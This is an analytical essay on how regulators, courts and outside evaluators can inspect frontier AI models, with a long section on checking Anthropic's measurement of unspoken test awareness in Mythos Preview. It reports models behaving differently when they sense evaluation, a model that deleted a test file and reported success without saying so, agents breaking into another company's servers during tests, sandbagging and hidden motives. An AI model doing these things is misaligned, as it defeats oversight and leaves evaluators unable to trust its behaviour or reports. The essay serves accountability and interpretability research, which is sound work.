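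OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

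There are no standards, as Anthropic also said in September. Their absence explains why the first agreements are cautious and uneven, but not why they fall short of "employee-like access", because OpenAI set that standard itself and its staff know what an employee can see. The promise to deepen access will be easier to judge once OpenAI and METR settle the scope of the monitoring assessment and Transluce returns in early 2027. OpenAI intends to show Transluce then how test results affect its decisions about releasing models, which would bring an outsider closer to checking whether the company acts on its own safety findings.

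## What laws and courts can compel developers to open

METR and Apollo Research work inside OpenAI under contracts, and a developer unhappy with such a contract can narrow the next one or refuse to sign it. A regulator or court can instead order the developer to provide access. How much an order adds depends on whether it covers the model itself or only documents about it, who can inspect them, and whether anyone else learns what the inspectors find.

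Until recently, European regulators had to rely on developers to offer access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without reaching that stage. A spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access. On August 2 the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, AI agents and many other products.

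### Requests for documents and answers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons.

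The European Commission's first step is to request information under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. It can demand the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The developer must answer, and it remains responsible if its lawyers send an incomplete or misleading reply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of its other enforcement powers, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information.

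Such a request gives the Commission outside-the-box access. The Commission could obtain a developer's internal test results or a description of how the developer's staff looked for deception in a model's activations, but the developer would write that description. METR's questionnaires to Anthropic were similarly limited, because the result depended on METR knowing what to ask next.

The threat of a fine should make a developer check its answers more carefully, though it may also make its lawyers word them more vaguely. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

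### Orders to open the model

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so only if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient for judging compliance, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The second reason applies particularly when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, raises a formal alert.

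Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights or activations. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under this regulation the Commission can ask for:

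- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"
- up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and possibly more

The third item appears to cover reading activations and steering, although the regulation uses neither term. The full list goes beyond any access that METR, Apollo Research or the government institutes have reported receiving. The Commission decides what access to require and must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. This avoids a problem with Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which left OpenAI to decide what the phrase meant.

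The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need to explain why it wants weights rather than just an API. The experiments described earlier could help. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's hidden layers helps a great deal in detecting lies but adds almost nothing when an auditor is estimating a fairness gap. A developer would therefore have a stronger argument that a demand for weights is disproportionate in a fairness audit than in a test for lying.

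Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model deliberately fails tests of biological knowledge. Testers using an API would see only the low scores. Permission to fine-tune was the most useful form of access in the British institute's sandbagging game. The regulation doesn't list fine-tuning, but its list isn't exhaustive, so the Commission could order the developer to provide a temporary copy on its own servers for experts to train. It could also set a minimum connection speed so that the developer couldn't technically comply while making the model too slow to test.

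Experts with access to the hosting infrastructure could also compare the hash of the weights that serve customers with the hash of the weights they tested, to check that the developer hadn't given them a better-behaved model.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This would keep test questions secret, as Google's trial did with secure enclaves. But logs help a developer find out who copied its weights. An enclave could serve both purposes better than switching off logging, by keeping a sealed log that neither side can open alone.

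### Who would inspect the model

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, and it can also invite other experts to apply and keep a standing list of those it accepts. In June 2026 the European Commission named the panel's 60 members, who have experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

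To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, but the rule affects many of the people who know most about testing leading models, because they learned it by working with the developers. Apollo Research has a contract with OpenAI, and Accenture has a large one with Anthropic. METR takes no money from either company, but it signs access agreements, and a contract can count even without payment. Academics have fewer such ties, and most of their experience of model internals comes from open-weight models.

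A developer can object in writing to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, but the developer has no veto. In voluntary testing, by contrast, the developer chooses its evaluators.

### What the public would hear

The Commission is a full accountability forum in Bovens's terms because it can question a developer, judge the answers and impose consequences. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

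Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it generally may not disclose business secrets it obtained for those proceedings. The independent experts must also keep the sensitive information they see confidential.

The regulation gives the Commission control over what counts as a secret. It can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version of each document and describe what each redaction removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also release information a company wants to keep secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must first warn the company and give it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a decision that gives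 its reasons and sets a release date at least a week later.

METR, by comparison, needed Anthropic's consent even to say that one of the company's redactions hid no intellectual property. A regulator with these powers could have ordered Anthropic to justify the redaction and then overruled it.

A company facing a fine has much stronger rights to see the evidence than the public does. It gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and receives every document that the findings mention, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and outside technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file if they don't pass on what they read. The regulation gives no similar right to journalists, researchers or people a model has harmed, who would depend on the Commission choosing to publish.

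### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

The Commission's orders are meant for cases where something may have gone wrong. Routine testing of new models follows the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily. The terms on evaluators are in the appendices to its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

Appendix 3.4 applies to all teams that evaluate a model, whether or not they work for the developer. They should get adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. They should also get the version with the fewest safety measures, the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. Finally, they should have enough computing power, staff and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests.

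An outside evaluator could cite the Code when asking for activations, but the Code's wording leaves unclear whether a developer must provide them. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which would make activations part of what every team must get. However, "as appropriate" leaves room for a developer to decide that its evaluators don't need them, and developers are also supposed to consider the security risks of deeper access. The AI Office could reject that decision, and even one rejection would show other developers what the Code requires.

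Appendix 3.5 requires tests by independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, and there must be no known difference between them that suggests a materially greater risk. A company's most capable new model would rarely qualify, but a smaller, cheaper one might. The reference model can have been on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, so outsiders may never have tested either model.

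The second exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer then has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could weaken the rule considerably, because few organisations are qualified and the developer writes the contract it offers them. If an evaluator refuses a contract that lets the developer veto publication, the developer could say that it searched and found nobody.

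The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Accenture might well meet the financial part, because it is too large to depend on Anthropic's payments. It would still fail the stricter test in the AI researchers' September letter, because it does other business with Anthropic.

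The definition also covers only how evaluators reach their conclusions, so an evaluator can be independent under the Code and still need the developer's approval to publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer sends its report on each model to the AI Office. Under the Code, it is expected to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive material.

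### What the Commission has done with its powers

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks. The other asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

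The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told a group of news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

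The Commission later asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its security and safety practices in response, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

A developer can answer most of these questions from its records. But the last one, whether a model's written reasoning still reflects what the model computes, requires experiments, such as Apollo Research's edits to o3's reasoning or a comparison of the reasoning with activations. From a written reply, the Commission would learn what the developer's own researchers had tried and how they interpreted the results. Of the Commission's questions so far, this one most clearly warrants an evaluation under Article 92.

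An evaluation would be the next step up. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the think tank that tested secure enclaves, urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Pour Demain has an interest here because it develops verification tools, but the point about self-declaration is accurate. As of late November, the only known steps were requests for information.

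The AI Office may have good reasons to go slowly. It can evaluate a model on the ground that a company's information is inadequate only if the company supplied that information under Article 91. It isn't clear that documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered before the formal requests count. The AI Office would avoid this problem by relying on the other ground, a risk to the EU as a whole, but a weak first case could still lead a court to narrow its powers.

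### Does the Act reach a model that is still being tested?

The summer's incidents happened during tests, so the Act may not cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption, which applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

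Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial one. The exemption looks stronger for the internal model than for the commercial one. The Commission could reply that the exemption was meant to protect work inside a laboratory, and that these agents had reached another company's servers.

The Code of Practice tends to support the Commission's position. Its glossary defines the "use" of a model to include use by the developer itself. In the Code, "model" generally means all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safety measures. A developer that signed the Code therefore agreed to assess more than the product it sells. But the Code can't extend the Act, and an internal research model may be a separate model rather than a version of a public one.

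Whether the exemption covers unreleased models matters particularly for white-box access. Researchers learn most about how a dangerous behaviour arises by examining a model during training, and developers now use some of their most capable models internally for long periods before release, or never release them. If the exemption covers those models, the Commission could order a company to open the weights of an older, released model but not those of an unreleased model that caused an incident.

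### Laws that ask mainly for documents

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and, before they release a new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, an area where the EU's powers are most doubtful. The law doesn't require an outside audit or give anyone access to a model's weights or activations. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

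China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require disclosure to regulators, not to the public. When officials inspect a service, its provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and how its algorithm works. It must also provide necessary technical and data support, a phrase broad enough to cover access to the model if officials demanded it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

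| Rule | What the developer opens | Who sees it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and written answers | The Commission | Nothing by right |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model, up to its weights and hosting infrastructure | The Commission and its experts | Nothing by right |
| EU Code of Practice | The model and internal information, with activations "as appropriate" | Evaluators the developer appoints | A summary, in some cases |
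| California's SB 53 | Documents | The public and a state office | Published reports, with redactions explained |
| China's interim rules | Explanations and technical support | Regulators | Nothing by right |

California's rule gives the public the most information but opens the least of the model. This is partly inevitable, because publishing a closed model's weights would end its secrecy. It is less obvious why a regulator that has examined a model shouldn't have to publish at least its conclusions.

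In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill closer to the European approach, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. As introduced, it would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part before release and to hand over material on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. Developers who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department could therefore demand the weights themselves, whereas the EU's regulation leaves open whether experts would ever hold a copy or only work with the model on the developer's machines. If the department collected copies from several companies, it would be an attractive target for thieves.

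### What people in lawsuits have obtained

Courts can order a company to show evidence to an opponent who needs it for a case, but they don't inspect whole industries. Judges usually attach a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case in New Jersey, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. The defence wanted its experts to examine the source code before the court decided whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, said the code was a trade secret. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the code disclosed to the defence under a protective order.

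The company had argued that reading the code would be impractical. At ten lines an hour, a reviewer would need about eight and a half years of full-time work to read its roughly 170,000 lines. An auditor wouldn't read a language model's hundreds of billions of weights either. In a similar case about an AI model, an expert would need to run the model, record its activations and change them, so an order that only let the expert look at the file would be useless. The judge would have to order access more like the Commission's, with a working copy on secure machines, enough computing power, and freedom to choose the tests.

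Copyright suits against AI developers show how such arrangements work in practice, although the material inspected has mainly been training data. In the book authors' case against OpenAI, the parties agreed in 2024 that the plaintiffs' representatives would search the data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. In the case brought by *The New York Times* and other newspapers, OpenAI provided virtual machines for the search. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results on one of these machines, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI disputed their account. Whatever the cause, inspectors who work on a developer's own computers depend on the developer to be careful as well as honest.

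Protective orders also keep most of what the experts see hidden from the public. A defendant's expert who found a serious flaw in TrueAllele could describe it to the judge, but might not be allowed to warn defendants in other states whose cases relied on the same program. The public learns only what comes out in open court or in a judgment, and a settlement can keep that from coming out too.

American courts would also check whether a method for examining a model's internals is reliable before a jury hears the results. The lie detectors described earlier would have trouble meeting that standard, because they did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. A developer's lawyer could ask which kind of lie the case involved and whether anyone had tested the detector on it. Courts would probably accept simpler findings more readily, such as a model giving a different answer when an expert changes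 only an applicant's sex. Much of that evidence needs no access to internals.

A court can also stop a public body from relying on a secret method without forcing the company to disclose it. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their students' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. The company kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check whether it had calculated their scores correctly. In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claim that this violated their right to due process. He added that the proper remedy would be to overturn the district's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

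The judge's approach needs no expert who can interpret a model and creates no risk of theft. It works when a public body uses a system to make a decision about a particular person, because the body can go back to deciding in a way it can explain. It offers little protection against a model that breaks into a company's servers, because there is no decision based on the model for a court to set aside.

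## Whether outsiders can check what a developer says it found inside its model

Policy arguments already rely on what developers say they found inside their models. In May 2026, Apollo Research cited Anthropic's findings about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in arguing for deeper access. Anthropic had found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Anthropic published enough about its method to show what an outsider would need to check these numbers.

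### How Anthropic measured unspoken awareness

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the measurement. An AI auditor led the model through many invented situations, often by playing a user. Anthropic discarded the conversations in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. A grader then checked each of the model's replies in the remaining conversations for explicit remarks about being in a test.

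Anthropic used an activation verbaliser to look for awareness of being tested that the model's replies did not mention. The verbaliser is a copy of the model, retrained to take in the activations from one position in a text and write a short description of what they represent. Anthropic applied it to the end of the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the activations often contain information about the coming reply. If the description contained something like "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation", the grader counted the turn as showing awareness.

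Of all turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of being evaluated, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, divides that 7.6% into 6.5% that showed it only in the activations, 0.8% only in words and 0.3% in both.

The result depends heavily on whether conversations or full investigations are counted. Unspoken awareness appeared in at least one turn of 28.7% of conversations. It appeared in more than half of full investigations, which can include several conversations, although Anthropic thinks that closing "debrief" conversations about the test may explain part of this.

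The breakdown also suggests how much the verbaliser misses. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns (0.8% plus 0.3%), and the verbaliser found signs of awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns). The model may have noticed the test only while writing, after the position that the verbaliser read. Even so, a turn with no sign of awareness at that position isn't strong evidence that the model was unaware.

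As a control, Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes conversations, which resemble the audits more than routine programming does.

Anthropic also built a probe by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from those on matching prompts that announced a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic used it to choose examples that both methods flagged. In one, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to help a user buy weapons-grade uranium. Its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. The 6.5% figure comes from the verbaliser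 alone.

### What steering changed

Anthropic also examined whether representations of being tested affect behaviour. It compared pairs of prompts to find three directions in the activations, which represented recognising a test, sensing that someone is monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. It then weakened each direction at every layer while running an early version of Mythos Preview through a slightly different set of audits. For comparison, it steered with directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it.

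Weakening the three directions made the model mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it increased the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the early version misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

This is evidence that the model's sense of being tested prevents some bad behaviour. It does little to confirm the 6.5% figure, because Anthropic derived both the steering directions and the probe from contrasting prompts, and the probe agreed poorly with the verbaliser.

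Steering results can also be hard to interpret, because a change in behaviour shows that a direction matters but not what it represents. In a separate experiment on Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered a direction it had labelled "unsafe and risky code", in a transcript where the model searched for login credentials it shouldn't have had. Both strengthening and weakening the direction reduced this behaviour. The model stuck to ordinary methods when Anthropic weakened the direction, and often recognised the danger and refused when Anthropic strengthened it.

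### Where the 16% figure comes from

Apollo Research also cites a figure of 16%, which Anthropic obtained for a different model with a different counting rule. The test measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the model never mentioned being tested in this test, but descriptions of its activations showed awareness of being tested 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations.

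A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average squared distance

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview belongs to the same family. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain the training and the measurements on Opus 4.6. The autoencoders they tested recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

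For Opus 4.6 they read 50 random positions in the model's replies and counted the whole transcript as aware if any one description suggested awareness. If each description has an independent chance q of being flagged, the chance of counting a transcript is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A result of 16% then corresponds to q of about 0.35%. Reading 10 positions in the same transcripts would have given about 3.4%. These figures are rough because real descriptions aren't independent, but they show why the 16% for Opus 4.6 shouldn't be compared with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-position rule arbitrary. They recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

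### What an outsider would need

| Needed for a rerun | 6.5%, Mythos Preview | 16%, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with readable activations | Not published; Anthropic used several early versions | On sale to the public, without activations |
| The test conversations | Excerpts | Excerpts |
| The verbaliser | Not published | Not published, but training code and versions for open-weight models are available |
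| The probe | Method described, with a top-5% cut-off for choosing examples | Not used for this figure |
| The grader's instructions | Short description with an example | Published |
| The counting rule | One position per turn | Any of 50 positions per transcript |

Anthropic could publish some of the missing items without much risk. The probe is a single list of numbers, and the grader's instructions are ordinary text. Publishing all the test conversations would be riskier, because later models might learn to recognise them.

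The verbaliser is the hardest item to release because it is a modified copy of the model under study. An outsider who had it would have something close to the model's weights, so a faithful rerun has to happen on machines that Anthropic or a trusted host controls.

### Rerunning the analysis on the same model

The most direct check would be for an outsider to repeat the whole analysis on the same version of Mythos Preview. There is no such repeat in the published accounts of outside testing, and METR's review of Opus 4.6 relied on documents and written answers.

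The remote access described earlier would make a rerun practical, because the verbaliser could process the activations on the secure machine. An outsider could then read the descriptions, including those for the 9.4% of turns that Anthropic couldn't classify, and test how much the total changes with a stricter or looser grader.

A rerun would catch mistakes in grading and selective reporting. It might also produce a different number even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong, because the verbaliser picks its words partly at random and Anthropic has to choose which layer the verbaliser reads. The choice of layer mattered when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 from Marks's auditing game. A verbaliser that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the model's hidden motive, which was to exploit the system that scored it. One that read a layer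 two-thirds of the way through did not, although it often named individual habits that the motive had produced. An outsider who got 4% for Mythos Preview would need to know how much the result varies between verbalisers before accusing anyone of an error.

Two methods can also give conflicting results on the same transcript. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser described thoughts about a grader at about 10% of positions. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into labelled features, and found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is plausible,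 but an outsider with the same access could reasonably have trusted the autoencoder.

### Repeating the method on open-weight models

Researchers who can't see inside a closed model can test the same kind of method on an open-weight one. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, in 2024, and a second collection for Gemma 3 in December 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools that map how internal features in small open-weight models lead to an answer.

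The autoencoder method has now had several such tests. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained versions on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks with known answers. In one task, Qwen read essays, blog posts or book extracts and had to name the writer's native language, the writer's age group or the period of the book. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the original text. The activations therefore contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

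Another task is closer to the claims about Mythos Preview because it is about why a model did something. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the verbaliser's description to decide whether the mark had misled it. The researchers could check the judge's answer because they had also asked Qwen the question without the misleading mark. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, whatever changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the method. Scores on two other tasks fell with further training, even as the reconstructor kept getting better at recovering activations. A developer could therefore report improving reconstruction while its verbaliser became less useful for some audits.

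Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani did the work on an Anthropic fellowship, so their testing is careful but not independent. Two other studies test whether verbalisers still work on altered models, using models trained not to reveal a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the word from most of the altered models. Its autoencoders were better than a black-box method at detecting broader misbehaviour caused by narrow training, but worse than the best techniques for comparing models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the objection that a verbaliser merely paraphrases the text the model is reading. When three altered models read the same text, the verbaliser gave a different answer for each, which paraphrasing can't explain.

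A newer method from Anthropic is easier to copy. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in an activation affects the words a model is likely to produce later. For each layer ℓ they compute a table of numbers

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

over 1,000 prompts, where h(ℓ) is the activation at that layer and h(final) is the activation at the last layer, at the same or a later position. Multiplying an activation by J gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say. During safety tests of Claude, these lists sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown.

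This method, called the Jacobian lens, is less prone to fabrication than a verbaliser because it is a fixed calculation and doesn't generate text. It works best on ideas that fit in a single word. Its results support the general claim that Claude models can represent internally that they are being tested without mentioning it, but they don't show whether the 6.5% rate is accurate.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its findings about a "workspace" in language models before publishing them. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, contributed by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache asked whether ideas enter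 the workspace all at once, as conscious perceptions seem to in people. Anthropic added analyses that bear on the question, such as how the model handles ambiguous evidence. Critics without access to a model can therefore influence what its developer tests, although the developer still runs the experiments.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only some months, so researchers can find faults in a method on reasonably capable models while developers are still using it. If an academic shows that a verbaliser invents evidence of deception in an open-weight model, regulators have good reason to question similar evidence about a closed one.

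Tests on an open-weight model can't confirm a claim about Mythos Preview in particular, because the two models were trained differently and the behaviour in question may appear first in the most capable models. By the time an open-weight model is as capable, the developer may have replaced the one it made the claim about. Tests can also stop working as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at inferring writers' traits from the text alone, so the verbaliser had little to add in Bazzani and Mossing's tests of hidden knowledge. Cost is another limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 graphics processors for the main training stage of an autoencoder for a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, and they warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models.

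### Testing predictions through ordinary use

Some claims about a model's internals predict behaviour that anyone can observe. For example, if a model acts better when it recognises a test, disguising the test should make it act worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts from eleven tests to sound more natural, such as by turning a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The model's measured awareness of being tested was equal or lower in all eleven, although several of the differences could be chance. An outsider could give both versions to the public model and compare its behaviour, but couldn't see whether its awareness had changed.

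Unspoken awareness of being tested may not change the model's behaviour much. Mythos Preview had especially high rates of it in some audit scenarios, including those in which the model faced being shut down, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference between its alignment scores on these and on other scenarios. The steering results also suggest that the effect on behaviour is moderate.

Predictions can also fail because an outsider's settings differ from the developer's. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with hidden instructions indicating that the model would be rewarded for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the verbaliser's description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often. They also report that the original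 behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and appears impossible to reproduce through the public API. An outsider who tried the experiment through the API would see nothing unusual, and couldn't tell whether the claim was wrong or the settings were different.

Verbalisers are also untested on, or weak at, some of the predictions that would matter most to outsiders. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Adam Karvonen and others that used several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the methods did better than reading the transcript.

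### Blind tests with known answers

Nobody can look up whether a model "really" noticed a test, so the verbaliser's error rates on that question are unknown. They have a large effect on the result. If p is the true share of turns with awareness, s the share of those turns that the verbaliser catches, and f its rate of false alarms, the measured rate is

r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

which gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

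The verbaliser flagged awareness in 6.8% of Mythos Preview's turns, including turns where the model stated its awareness. The control suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. If the verbaliser detects every case, the true rate of awareness is about 6.5%. If it detects only 27% of cases, as the turns with stated awareness suggest, the true rate is about 24%. If it detects every case but false alarms are ten times as common in dramatic scenarios as in programming, the true rate is about 4%.

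Researchers can estimate s and f only when they already know the answer, as in the auditing games described earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the altered Haiku 3.5 for this. Anthropic had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of the systems that score chatbots, then taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, while hiding the reason. Without access to training data, an AI agent that could talk to the model and use an autoencoder identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%.

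That is a real improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so a clean report from such an audit would be weak evidence that a model had no hidden motive. Anthropic also built the altered model, the tool and the scoring system. The researchers found that an earlier grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to correct this. They checked the new grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand and then left it unchanged. The correction seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence their tool produces.

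An outside body could test a developer's methods much as medical laboratories are tested, with samples whose contents only the sender knows. It could ask the developer to prepare ten copies of a model, some with planted flaws chosen by the outside body, and have a separate team at the developer examine them without knowing which were which. Without seeing any activations itself, the outside body would learn how often the methods find the planted flaws. The test wouldn't show whether they also find flaws that arise naturally, and lie detectors for AI models have done much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

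### Why the same data can support different explanations

An outsider who got full access, reran everything and reproduced the 6.5% figure exactly would still have to decide what it means. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction can't settle this, because the reconstructor needs only a description that picks out the right activation. Such a description can still be wrong, just as people can find a man nicknamed "Tiny" in a crowd even if he is the tallest person there.

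According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an earlier decoder's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

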